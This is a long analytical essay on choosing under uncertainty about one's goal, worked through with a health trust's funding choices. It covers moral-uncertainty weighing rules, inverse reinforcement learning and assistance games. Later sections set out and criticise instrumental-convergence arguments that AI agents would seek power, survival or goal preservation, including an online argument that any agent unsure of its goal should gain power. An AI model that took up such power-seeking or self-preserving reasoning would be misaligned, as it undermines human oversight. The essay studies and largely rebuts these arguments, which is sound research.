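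One proposal is to equalise the variance of the theories' scores by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. One argument for this is geometrical. Each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the scores it gives to the options. Theories that give every option the same score lie on a line and have no influence on the choice. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equalising the standard deviations gives the theories equal influence. A second argument, based on how much the choice improves by a theory's own standard when that theory is given slightly more credence, leads to the same rule.

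Variance normalisation treats the two-category theory more sensibly, but the useless programme still changes the winner. At even weights, with each theory's average set to zero under the variance rule, the scores are:

| Rule | Agenda | Screening | Pain clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | Original three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Equal ranges | Useless programme added | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
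| Equal variances | Original three | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Equal variances | Useless programme added | −0.13 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

MacAskill and colleagues know that their rule can behave like this. Measuring the spread over all conceivable options would avoid the problem, but nobody knows where a pain clinic stands among them, so they tentatively prefer to use only the available options. They add that tactical voting is no danger, since theories are not agents and cannot misreport their rankings. Trustees are agents, however, and any of them could tilt the result by proposing something absurd.

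### Voting and bargaining

Some goals rank the options but don't define how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda count, in which an option's score under each goal is the number of options below it minus the number above it. This discards too much information for the trust's decision. At even weights all three programmes tie at zero, and at any other weights screening or the clinic wins. General practice can never win outright, because the count ignores how close a second it is.

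The count also depends on how the options are divided up. MacAskill and colleagues imagine somebody who can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flicking a switch that diverts it towards one person, or by pushing a man in front of it. With one set of credences, diverting the train beats doing nothing by 50 to 40. If the switch can go left or right with the same result, and each direction counts as a separate option, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two ways of flicking the switch together have the size of one option, though somebody still has to decide what the sizes are.

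An agent may have some goals that share a scale and others that do not. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests averaging the comparable theories into one "virtual" theory before dealing with the rest. This can go wrong, as an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows:

- A goal with weight 4/9 only ranks the options, with A first, B second and C last.
- A goal with weight 2/9 scores them 20, 10 and 0.
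- A goal with weight 3/9 scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale.

The average of the two scored goals favours C and has a combined weight of 5/9, so C wins. If the agent drops the goal that scores A at 20 and scales up the other weights, A wins, even though A was best under the dropped goal. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend putting all the goals on a common scale in one step.

Bargaining is another way to avoid comparing units. Suppose a negotiator represents each goal. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 rule selects the option with the largest product of the negotiators' gains over what they would get if talks failed. If the trust would fund nothing after failed talks, the products are 100 × 20 = 2,000 for screening, 900 for the clinic and 4,200 for general practice. Measuring pain in months multiplies all three by 12, so general practice still has the largest product.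 Including the useless programme doesn't change the choice, since the negotiator for longer lives would never accept it.

However, the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If deadlock would cause 200 extra years of severe pain, the products become 22,000 for screening, 2,900 for the clinic and 18,200 for general practice, so screening wins. The side with more to fear from deadlock gets a worse deal. People do bargain like that, but it's hard to see why a weaker bargaining position should affect the trust's goal.

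Letting each programme's context decide which goal matters most for it can favour a programme that is worse than another under every goal. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of rules for adjusting credences to context can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that an option cannot win if every theory ranks it below the same alternative. Suppose a mobile clinic would add 65 life-years and relieve 55 years of pain, while general practice would add more life-years and relieve 60 years of pain. If the trustees judge the mobile clinic by life-years and general practice by pain, the mobile clinic wins by 65 to 60, even though general practice is better under both goals.

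### Scales that theories share

MacAskill and colleagues normalise by variance only when theories have no common scale, and they think many theories have one. For example, if two forms of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count, it is natural to assume that a human life matters equally in both. Range normalisation would rule this out. If one option contains 100 people and 800 animals that each count for half a person, the theory that includes animals has five times the range, so range normalisation makes each human life count for a fifth as much in that theory as in the other.

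The same trouble arises when someone gradually loses all their values. They first stop believing that art matters, then that other people do, and finally that their own happiness does. Less and less seems to be at stake for them. But if every theory must have the same range or variance, their remaining values have to count for more after each loss, so the total at stake stays the same until they lose the last value, when it drops to zero.

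A third goal can sometimes supply the missing exchange rate. Suppose a trustee thinks longer lives and less pain might both matter, and is sure that if they do, a year of pain relief is worth half a life-year. The trustee can reasonably use that rate to compare the view that only longer lives matter with the view that only less pain matters. With even weights, general practice then scores 50, the clinic 27.5 and screening 55, so screening is the best choice. A trustee who thinks the two goods would be incomparable even if both mattered has no such rate to use.

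A trustee who is unsure of the rate may also find that the ranking depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a year of pain relief is equally likely to be worth one life-year or three. Measured in life-years, it is worth two on average, and the clinic and general practice tie at 95. Measured in years of pain relief, a life-year is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3. General practice then scores about 53 and the clinic about 48. To avoid this inconsistency, the trustee has to decide whether the three-to-one rate means that pain matters more than it does at the one-to-one rate, or that life matters less.

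MacAskill and colleagues argue that such questions have answers. In their example, someone who used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers comes to value everyone's equally. She may now care about strangers as much as she used to care about her family, or care about her family only as much as she used to care about strangers. Both new views rank every option the same way, but more is at stake under the first. They explain the difference by treating choiceworthiness as an absolute quantity, as some philosophers treat mass, so two theories can rank all options identically but differ in how much everything matters.

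If this view is right, each multiple of a theory is a separate theory, and agents must use intuition and argument to divide their credence among the multiples, as they do elsewhere in ethics. This may explain what it means for a rate to be correct, but it gives the trustees no way to measure which rate is correct, and they can't get one from their causal model either.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

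Once the scales are fixed, a theory with very high stakes can dominate the average even if it is very unlikely. A trustee who is 99.9% confident in longer lives might give the remaining 0.1% to a view on which screening healthy people is as bad as losing a million life-years. That credence lowers the expected score of screening from about 100 to about −900. If the wrong is infinitely bad, any credence above zero is enough for that view to dominate.

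MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case that Hedden uses against the rule in *Does mite make right?* (2016). An agent can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, the rule recommends the increase unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters. Hedden calls this crazy and argues that weighting the units differently would only make the average-happiness theory dominate in other cases.

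MacAskill and colleagues think it is overconfident to give no credence to theories on which some acts are infinitely wrong, since serious philosophers have held that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Letting such theories determine the choice doesn't work either, because an agent who gives some credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong should also give some to one on which failing to save a life is infinitely wrong. Almost every option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

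They mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for example when somebody gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven. They expect any good solution there to work for moral theories too. That is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't tell the trustees what to do. They also suggest that absolute prohibitions may only rank options, in which case the Borda count would keep them from dominating. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises maximising expected choiceworthiness as a foundation and proposes non-fanatical ways of aggregating the theories.

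### Acting on the likeliest goal

An agent could avoid both the exchange rates and the fanaticism by acting on whichever goal it thinks most likely to be right. A trust that was 51% confident that longer lives were the right goal would fund screening, but would switch to the clinic if its confidence fell to 49%. It would never fund general practice, however good a compromise that was.

A deeper problem with the rule is that its recommendation depends on how one divides up the goals. Suppose the trustees who are 51% confident in longer lives realise that this goal covers two views, one that counts every life-year equally and one that gives slightly more weight to the young. If they are 26% confident in the first and 25% in the second, less pain becomes the most likely goal at 49%, and they have to switch to the clinic, even though both views about longer lives favour screening.

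The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain they will never face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real theories would then split into a great many versions. Someone might be 98% confident in prioritarianism but divide that confidence equally among 98 versions that differ only in rare cases. Each version would have only 1% credence, so a person with 2% credence in utilitarianism would have to act as a utilitarian.

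Choosing the option most likely to be right, instead of following the most likely theory, solves the counting problem. But it still ignores how serious a mistake would be. Under this rule, an agent who is 51% confident that one option is slightly better and 49% confident that it is gravely wrong would have to choose that option.

### Whether to hedge at all

All these rules assume that uncertainty about what matters should affect what one does. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies this. Carla is baking a cake and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha wants a steak and has concluded, after studying the arguments, that eating meat is almost certainly permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla would be wrong to use the bottle even if it contains syrup. But he thinks that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak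 if she is right about meat, and that the mere chance she is mistaken should not change what she eats.

He first attacks the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If Martha is sure of that principle and aware of her own doubt, she can deduce that eating the steak is wrong. She then can't coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible, which seems absurd for such a hard question. The argument works against that principle, but most defenders of hedging state their conclusion in terms of a different standard. MacAskill and colleagues call the hedged option "appropriate", and the doctor who splits the dose can coherently think that this is both appropriate and slightly wrong.

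Weatherson objects more broadly that people who avoid moral risk care about doing right as such, instead of about animals or patients, and that this is an unattractive kind of fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares about both. Sepielli (2016) denies both that hedging requires this motive and that the motive is bad. He also argues that an agent's motives do not determine whether hedging is correct.

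Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that an agent who is unsure what morality requires should do whatever it actually requires. She considers an agent who is 90% sure that an act is required and that omitting it would be a minor wrong, but who thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. Hedging would mean refraining from the act. Harman argues that if hedging were right, people who did terrible things because of a false moral view would be blameless, and they are not. MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone does not excuse anyone, though an honest effort to find the truth may. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, defends a version of hedging as an account of a person's best attempt to do what they have objective reason to do.

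Hedden argues that normative and descriptive uncertainty differ because people can in principle find out normative facts, whereas some descriptive facts are out of reach. He also holds that normative facts affect what we ought to do whether or not we are aware of them. The example of the digit of pi seems a good reply to the first point. Anyone can in principle calculate the digit, but someone who has to bet before doing so should still treat the chance of a 7 as one in ten.

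General practice is a harder case for the critics, because it is certainly not the best programme if the right goal is either longer lives or less pain. Trustees who followed Harman's advice would have to choose between the other two programmes without knowing which was right. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, uses cases like this, in which the sensible option is certainly not the best, to argue that the apparent difference between moral and factual uncertainty can be explained away. Harman could answer that advice may be correct even when nobody knows how to follow it. What to do in the meantime would still be a separate question, and expected choiceworthiness is at least an attempt to answer it.

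### Doubt about the weighing rule

The trustees may also be unsure which weighing rule to use. At even weights, they would fund general practice if the scales are one-to-one, but the clinic if pain relief counts three times as heavily. They could give each rule a credence and average again, but they would then need a scale for comparing the rules, and they could doubt that scale too.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the regress need not be infinite. A person may be able to doubt the rule at any given level, but it doesn't follow that they can doubt the rules at every level at once, and human beings cannot think about that many levels. They suggest following the rule at the first level about which one has no doubts. Someone who has never considered whether a rule is true counts as having no doubts about it.

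This is more helpful to a trustee who has never thought about the next level. A trustee who has seen the clinic and the general practice swap ranks when the scale changes, and who finds neither scale compelling, is still unsure at the level where they must choose. MacAskill and colleagues point out that everyone who believes in rational choice faces this problem, because people can also doubt how to act when the facts are uncertain. Even the rule "deal with uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who do not believe it.

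## What to do when the goal is unknown

All the weighing rules require a list of candidate goals and a degree of confidence in each, but an agent may have neither. Suppose the trust's founding deed has gone missing and everyone who read it has died. The new trustees don't know whether the founders cared about longer lives, less pain or something nobody has thought of. One of them might still propose keeping the trust solvent, holding the money in reserve and learning as much as possible about the town's health, because these steps would serve almost any purpose the deed might state.

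A causal model shows which resources help with which ends. If some resources help with nearly every end, perhaps causal knowledge alone can tell an agent what to do, without the agent having to choose a goal. Some people go further and conclude that an agent that doesn't know its goal therefore has one, which is to gain power.

### States that lead to more outcomes

Some states of the world lead to more outcomes than others, regardless of what anyone values. Suppose the trust can buy either a scanner, which is good only for screening, or a plain building, which it can fit out next year as a pain clinic, a general practice or a maternity unit. If the trustees think each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the founders would have liked best, there is a 3/4 probability that the building can lead to the best outcome.

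However, the building is the better purchase only if the trustees will learn something about the purpose before they fit it out. Suppose the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the trustees must choose without knowing the values, they can expect the same average value from the scanner as from any use of the building, so the extra options are worth nothing to them. But if they will learn the values before choosing a use, they can pick the best of three, which on average is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

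### Useful for most goals

Philosophers have long drawn conclusions from what helps with most goals, and Sharadin traces this idea through several of them in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading, Kant held that people have a reason to help others in need because limited beings, whatever their goals, will sometimes need help themselves. John Rawls held that rational people want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life. Both used the idea to reach reassuring conclusions about cooperation and justice.

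Alongside his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom put forward an alarming thesis about instrumental convergence. It holds that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, better thinking, better technology, more resources and the preservation of one's present goals. An agent with a goal for the distant future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which nobody has a drive to do, but which people do because not filing causes trouble for most other things they want.

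If the thesis is true, people can sometimes recognise a strategy without knowing the goal behind it. *Instrumental convergence*, an online article, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who came across it could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it for some purpose, because such a machine would be useful for many different purposes.

The instrumental convergence thesis relies on an inference from what would help agents achieve their goals to what they will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this inference needs a separate defence. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument that powerful AI systems would disempower humanity needs an even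 stronger premise, that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad finds that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish this premise.

Sharadin's own objection concerns the word "promote". On the usual view, people have an instrumental reason to do something when doing it promotes one of their goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. The claim that nearly every agent has a reason to acquire enormous resources therefore assumes that acquiring them would promote nearly every goal, and one can't assess that assumption without an account of what it means to promote a goal.

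According to probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal, roughly, by making the goal more likely to be achieved. In *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, Sharadin and Dellsén propose instead that an action promotes a desire only relative to another possible action, when it leads to a better expected fit between the desire and the world than that other action would. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the alarming version of the thesis.

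Whether fund-raising promotes the trust's goal depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a year of fund-raising would eventually add 40 life-years, while running the screening programme would add 100. Fund-raising then promotes longer lives compared with doing nothing, but not compared with screening. "Money helps with almost any goal" may be true of money that arrives free, but the trustees have to spend a year raising it. Even where raising money does promote a goal, that is only one reason to do it, and the trustees' reasons for doing other things may outweigh it.

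### Drawing desires at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, puts the thesis in a form that decision theory can test. Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent that knows its own desires, and an observer who knows nothing about them. The desires assign a number to each of a finite set of possible worlds. The observer treats these numbers as random draws that satisfy three conditions:

- The expected value is the same for every world.
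- Each world is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

The observer then asks how likely the agent is to choose each available act. Gallow uses a deliberately weak sense of "convergent", in which an act is convergent if its probability is above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts.

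For any two acts in a one-off decision, Gallow proves that the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Buying the building has no advantage over buying the scanner when those are the only two acts and each has a settled outcome. With three or more acts, the probabilities can come apart. Gallow adds the assumption that the values are normally distributed, and takes each world to include a record of what the agent did, so that no two acts can lead to the same world. The observer's uncertainty about the expected utility of an act A then has a spread proportional to

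‖P_A‖ = √(Σ_W P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results and 0.5 for one with four. An average over many worlds tends to be middling, so an act that leaves a lot to chance is less likely to come out on top (and less likely to come last).

The effect is small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts with one, two and four equally likely results have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that when there are n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts that minimum is 25%, so no act can have a probability above 50%. The effect also doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that improves its own mind will find it harder to foresee what it will do afterwards, which leaves more to chance.

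Gallow finds a larger effect when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose it sees a different prize on each of ten days and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so an observer should be 90% confident that the agent will wait on the first day. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open both in agents that commit to a whole plan and in agents that reconsider at every step.

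Keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice again if it survives. If the game lasts up to nine rounds, there are ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans would have a 90% chance of pulling it.

Gallow also finds that in many simple cases the agent is more likely than not to keep its present desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to do so. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it supports Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Gallow stressed in reply to a reader that an act may remain very unlikely despite a "bias" towards it. For example,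 in a choice among 1,000 acts, an act five times as likely as the average would have a probability of only 0.5%.

A reader of an early draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that most agents with random desires would improve their technology early on, because it would give them more control over what happens later. Gallow replied that plans of this kind are more numerous but also less predictable, which creates two competing biases, and that it is hard to say which is stronger. The reader answered that comparing plans in pairs is the wrong test. If nine out of ten plans begin by improving technology, the best plan will begin that way 90% of the time, even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. The reader also proposed a case with neither bias, in which every result is certain and better technology makes each later action bigger without adding more actions,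 and still expected most agents to want the technology.

### Where the measure comes from

Whether the reader is right depends on how one samples the desires. Suppose the trust can add or remove one hospital bed now, or hire a builder first and then add or remove ten. If the values of the four outcomes are independent, as Gallow assumes, the best outcome requires the builder half the time. If every candidate goal instead steadily favours more beds or steadily favours fewer, the best outcome always requires the builder. Both cases have the same causal model, and in both each goal is exactly as likely as its opposite. They differ only in the measure over goals, which assigns a weight to each set of possible goals.

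Gallow's measure seems unrealistic here, because someone who would love ten more beds would presumably also be glad of nine. This is a good reason to doubt that the model predicts how real agents behave, and it makes the case for gaining power stronger than Gallow allows. But this objection still relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, and other such judgements weaken the case. For example, if many of the candidate goals include disturbing the hospital as little as possible, they favour changing one bed over changing ten.

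The answer also depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose the scanner could go in any of seven rooms, and the trustees count each room as a separate outcome with the same chance of being best. Seven of the ten outcomes are now downstream of the scanner, so the probability that the building leads to the best one falls from 3/4 to 3/10. The choice of room probably doesn't matter, but that judgment is already a view about what the founders cared about.

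When the goal is unknown, one can't choose between acts by counting the goals that favour each. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Thorstad describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues as an attempt to show that, in some sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. But there are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" has no meaning without a measure over them.

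Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the concept has been defined so vaguely that it may never have made any meaningful predictions about the real world, and suspects that nobody can repair it. This is a fair criticism of the usual wording, since "a wide range of final goals" implies nothing definite until someone specifies how to weight the goals and which choices the agent has. But "incoherent" goes too far, because Gallow's model gives exact answers once these are specified. Other equally exact models give different answers, so anyone who relies on the thesis has to say which version they mean and why its measure is the right one.

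An observer who only wants to predict what agents will do can look for evidence about the measure. How people build an artificial agent affects which goals it ends up with, so a causal study of that process could show which goals are common. Gallow recommends empirical work of this kind. The trustees can do something similar as long as they are asking what the missing deed contained. If 80% of the surviving deeds from that period are about pain, the missing one probably is too.

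The trustees may instead be asking what the trust *ought* to aim at. In that case, the fact that most trusts aim to relieve pain supports that goal only if the trustees already think that trusts tend to choose well. They need that assumption, or some other way of weighting the goals, in addition to the causal facts.

### Preparing for any goal

Some people in online debates about AI make a bolder argument. They say that an agent that knows its goal should pursue it, one that knows it has no goal can do whatever it likes, and one that doesn't know its goal should prepare for any goal. They add that no agent can ever be certain there is no goal it ought to have, so every agent should prepare by gaining power. Seeking power would then be the one objective goal, which an agent could derive by logic from its own ignorance. A fully rational agent would give up every other goal for it, and Bostrom's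 claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal would be false.

The argument is right that an unknown goal is different from no goal. People can be in danger without knowing of any threat, which is why it makes sense to have a medical check-up while feeling well. Likewise, the trustees would be wrong to act as though the founders had no purpose just because the deed is missing.

Check-ups make sense for people who want to be healthy, but an agent could accept that it might one day discover a goal and not care whether it would then be able to achieve it. Saying that the agent should prepare is already a claim about what it ought to do, and it needs a premise such as "one ought to be ready to do whatever one may turn out to have reason to do". This principle is attractive, and a defender could say that it is part of rationality, just as taking the means to one's ends is. It would still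 be a principle about how to act, and no causal model contains such a principle.

The advice to gain power also depends on how much weight each possible goal gets. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to having as many paperclips as possible and having as few as possible. Making a paperclip then helps one goal exactly as much as it harms the other. A defender of the advice can fairly reply that power is more flexible than paperclips, since an agent that gains resources now and learns later which goal is right can use those resources either to make paperclips or to destroy them.

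However, some possible goals are opposed to power itself, such as using as few resources as possible or never controlling anyone else. An agent that spent years accumulating power would have failed at these goals before it learned that one of them was right. It can set them aside only if it thinks they are unlikely or unimportant, and it has no grounds for thinking so if it doesn't know its goal. Some defenders of the argument reply that an unknown goal might have infinite value, which would outweigh everything else however small the chance. But an agent that can't rule out infinite value in having power can't rule it out in refusing power either. Infinite stakes raise the same problem in moral theories.

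If the measure does favour preparing, power is worth having as a means to the unknown goal, but that doesn't make it a final goal. The argument's first step implies that an agent that found out its goal should pursue it, and should give up its power if the goal required that. An agent also can't prepare equally for everything. Money spent on scanners can't be spent on nurses, so at some point the agent has to find out more about what it is preparing for.

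The trustees can work out how long preparation is worth its cost. Suppose some old letters narrow the founders' purpose down to longer lives or less pain, with even odds. As before, general practice scores 65 if the trustees act now, and they would average 95 if they knew the purpose. Suppose also that waiting a year to search for the deed would shrink every programme by 10%. If the chance of finding the deed is p, waiting is worth

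0.9 × [95p + 65(1 − p)],

which is more than 65 only when p is above about 24%. If the chance is lower, they should fund general practice now. If they have no way of ever finding out the purpose, each year of waiting costs them 10% and gains them nothing, and a trust that went on preparing for ever would never lengthen a life or relieve any pain.

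## How an agent learns its goal, and when it can influence the answer

Suppose the trustees search for the deed and find only the minutes of the founders' meetings. The minutes show that the founders had the same three programmes to choose from and picked screening every year for twenty years. A record like this is often the only evidence of an agent's goal. Computer scientists call the task of inferring a goal from such a record inverse reinforcement learning. They usually express the goal as a reward function, which is like a utility function but can assign a number to each step.

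### What a record of choices reveals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this task has two unknowns. One is the reward function R. The other is the planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the policy that they produce together, p(R). Some planner connects any given reward function to any given policy, if only the one that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Without an assumption about the planner, the minutes therefore rule out no goal at all. The founders may have been:

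- competent people who wanted longer lives
- hopeless planners who wanted less pain and always picked the programme that relieved the least of it
- people with no goal, who funded screening out of habit
- people whose only goal was to fund screening

Minutes from years when the founders had other options might rule out the hopeless planners. But however many minutes we read, we couldn't rule out that the founders wanted people to die young and always chose the worst means of achieving this, because such founders would always act exactly like competent founders who wanted people to live long.

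Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong candidates. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. The last two explanations on the list need very little code beyond the policy itself, so they are among the simplest available. The explanation with incompetent founders who wanted people to die young is about as simple as the one with competent founders who wanted the opposite, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

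A realistic account of human beings has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An observer would have to measure that effect to find out what the chocolate was worth to them. The results about simple explanations hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they argue for this informally.

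Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point that one can't get from what is to what ought to be without extra assumptions. Yet people guess each other's goals every day, and their guesses often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can be modest. If the trustees assume only that the founders served their own goal better than chance, they can rule out that the founders were hopeless planners or wanted early deaths. They would need a further assumption to rule out that the founders cared only about funding screening.

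An observer who knows exactly how an agent plans may still be unable to determine its goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data would reveal about an agent when the observer already knows how it plans. In the earlier screening example, screening adds 120 life-years if the hospital hires a second surgeon, which has a probability of 3/4, and 40 if it doesn't. Rational founders who count life-years value screening at 100. So do rational founders with the odd goal of valuing screening at 80 if the hospital hires the surgeon and 160 if it doesn't, since 3/4 × 80 + 1/4 × 160 = 100.

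Both sets of founders make the same choices among the programmes in their own town, so it doesn't matter there which goal the trustees attribute to them. But in a town where the chance of hiring a surgeon is only 1/4, the first goal values screening at 60 and general practice at 70, while the odd goal values screening at 140. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors have no limit if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. A reward function that fits all of an agent's behaviour in one environment can then give an action *any* value in another where the action's outcomes have different probabilities.

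Watching the founders in several towns or asking them to compare particular outcomes would narrow the possibilities. Their comparisons can be more informative if they sometimes make mistakes. Founders who never err reveal only which outcome they prefer, but if founders err less often as the gap between outcomes grows, their error rate also reveals the size of the gap. Under a commonly used formula, a founder picks the better outcome 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 88% of the time when it is better by two.

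This works only if the formula is right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely right. Most models assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have evidence against both. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors about the reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

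An observer who cannot experiment may also mistake a sign of something people value for part of it. The forum post *Problems with learning values from observation* gives an example in which happiness depends only on a chemical in the brain, and people smile only when they have enough of it. A learner might notice that people who smile report more happiness and conclude that smiling is partly responsible. One reply points out that observation alone can sometimes correct this mistake, because among people with the same amount of the chemical, those who smile will report no more happiness than those who don't.

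### Whether there is a single goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze would count as wanting cheese. But if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random reaches the hole as well as any other behaviour. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole then depends on how the observer sets up the model.

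The first mouse's exact goal is also unclear. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or later, or it might just want to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes its goal harder to infer, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may be bad at picking up the scent. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since one explanation changes the planner and the other doesn't.

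Experiments can resolve much of this vagueness, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse still comes. However, an observer can always think of a further distinction that no experiment has tested, so the answer depends partly on which goals the observer considered. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. That seems right, but some models fit much better than others. If a mouse reaches the cheese in fifty different mazes, "it wants cheese" predicts its behaviour far better than "it wants to go north".

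### Learning from someone who knows

An agent can do more than study old records if somebody who knows the goal is available. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible goals and updates them as it watches the person act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) helped establish this approach. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, while its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers a repeated version in which the machine sees the person's action each round but never the preference behind it.

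The person in such a game has a reason to teach the robot the goal as well as to act on it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games and reports solutions in which the person chooses actions that convey the goal and the robot interprets them accordingly.

A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can become impossible to correct. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. For one target shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the other, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person plays perfectly but ignores the robot, so it expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the first shape is the goal and 1/2 if the second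 is. If it starts with probability b for the first shape and sees a block at the side, its new probability is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. In that case, a person who wants the first shape has no move that will stop the robot from building the second, because even the best available evidence, putting the block at the side, isn't enough.

Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly for their effect on the robot. Moves that are equally good for building can then have different meanings, and in the class of games they study, one move is enough to identify the goal. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

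In all these games, the person has the goal before the robot acts, and the robot can only learn it. This is a strong assumption. If an agent's goal is whatever its teacher ends up saying, and the agent can affect what the teacher says, then it can affect its own goal.

### A child who asks a parent

Designers often can't write down everything they want, so they give the agent an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls this a proxy reward and says designers commonly fit one to people's choices. If the agent keeps learning its goal while it acts, people should be able to correct the approximation. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examine how this can go wrong in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

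Their main example is a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child will ask one parent, and the answer will settle which career is the goal. Banking is the easier goal. The child will get a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if it is to become a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues draw two causal graphs of such a process. In both, the agent's policy affects its actions, and the environment affects what the agent observes. The actions and observations make up the agent's history, and its final reward depends on its history and its goal. In the first graph, an arrow runs from the history to the goal, so the goal depends on the policy through the history. In the second, the arrow runs from the environment to the goal instead, so the policy can affect what the agent finds out about its goal, but not what the goal is.

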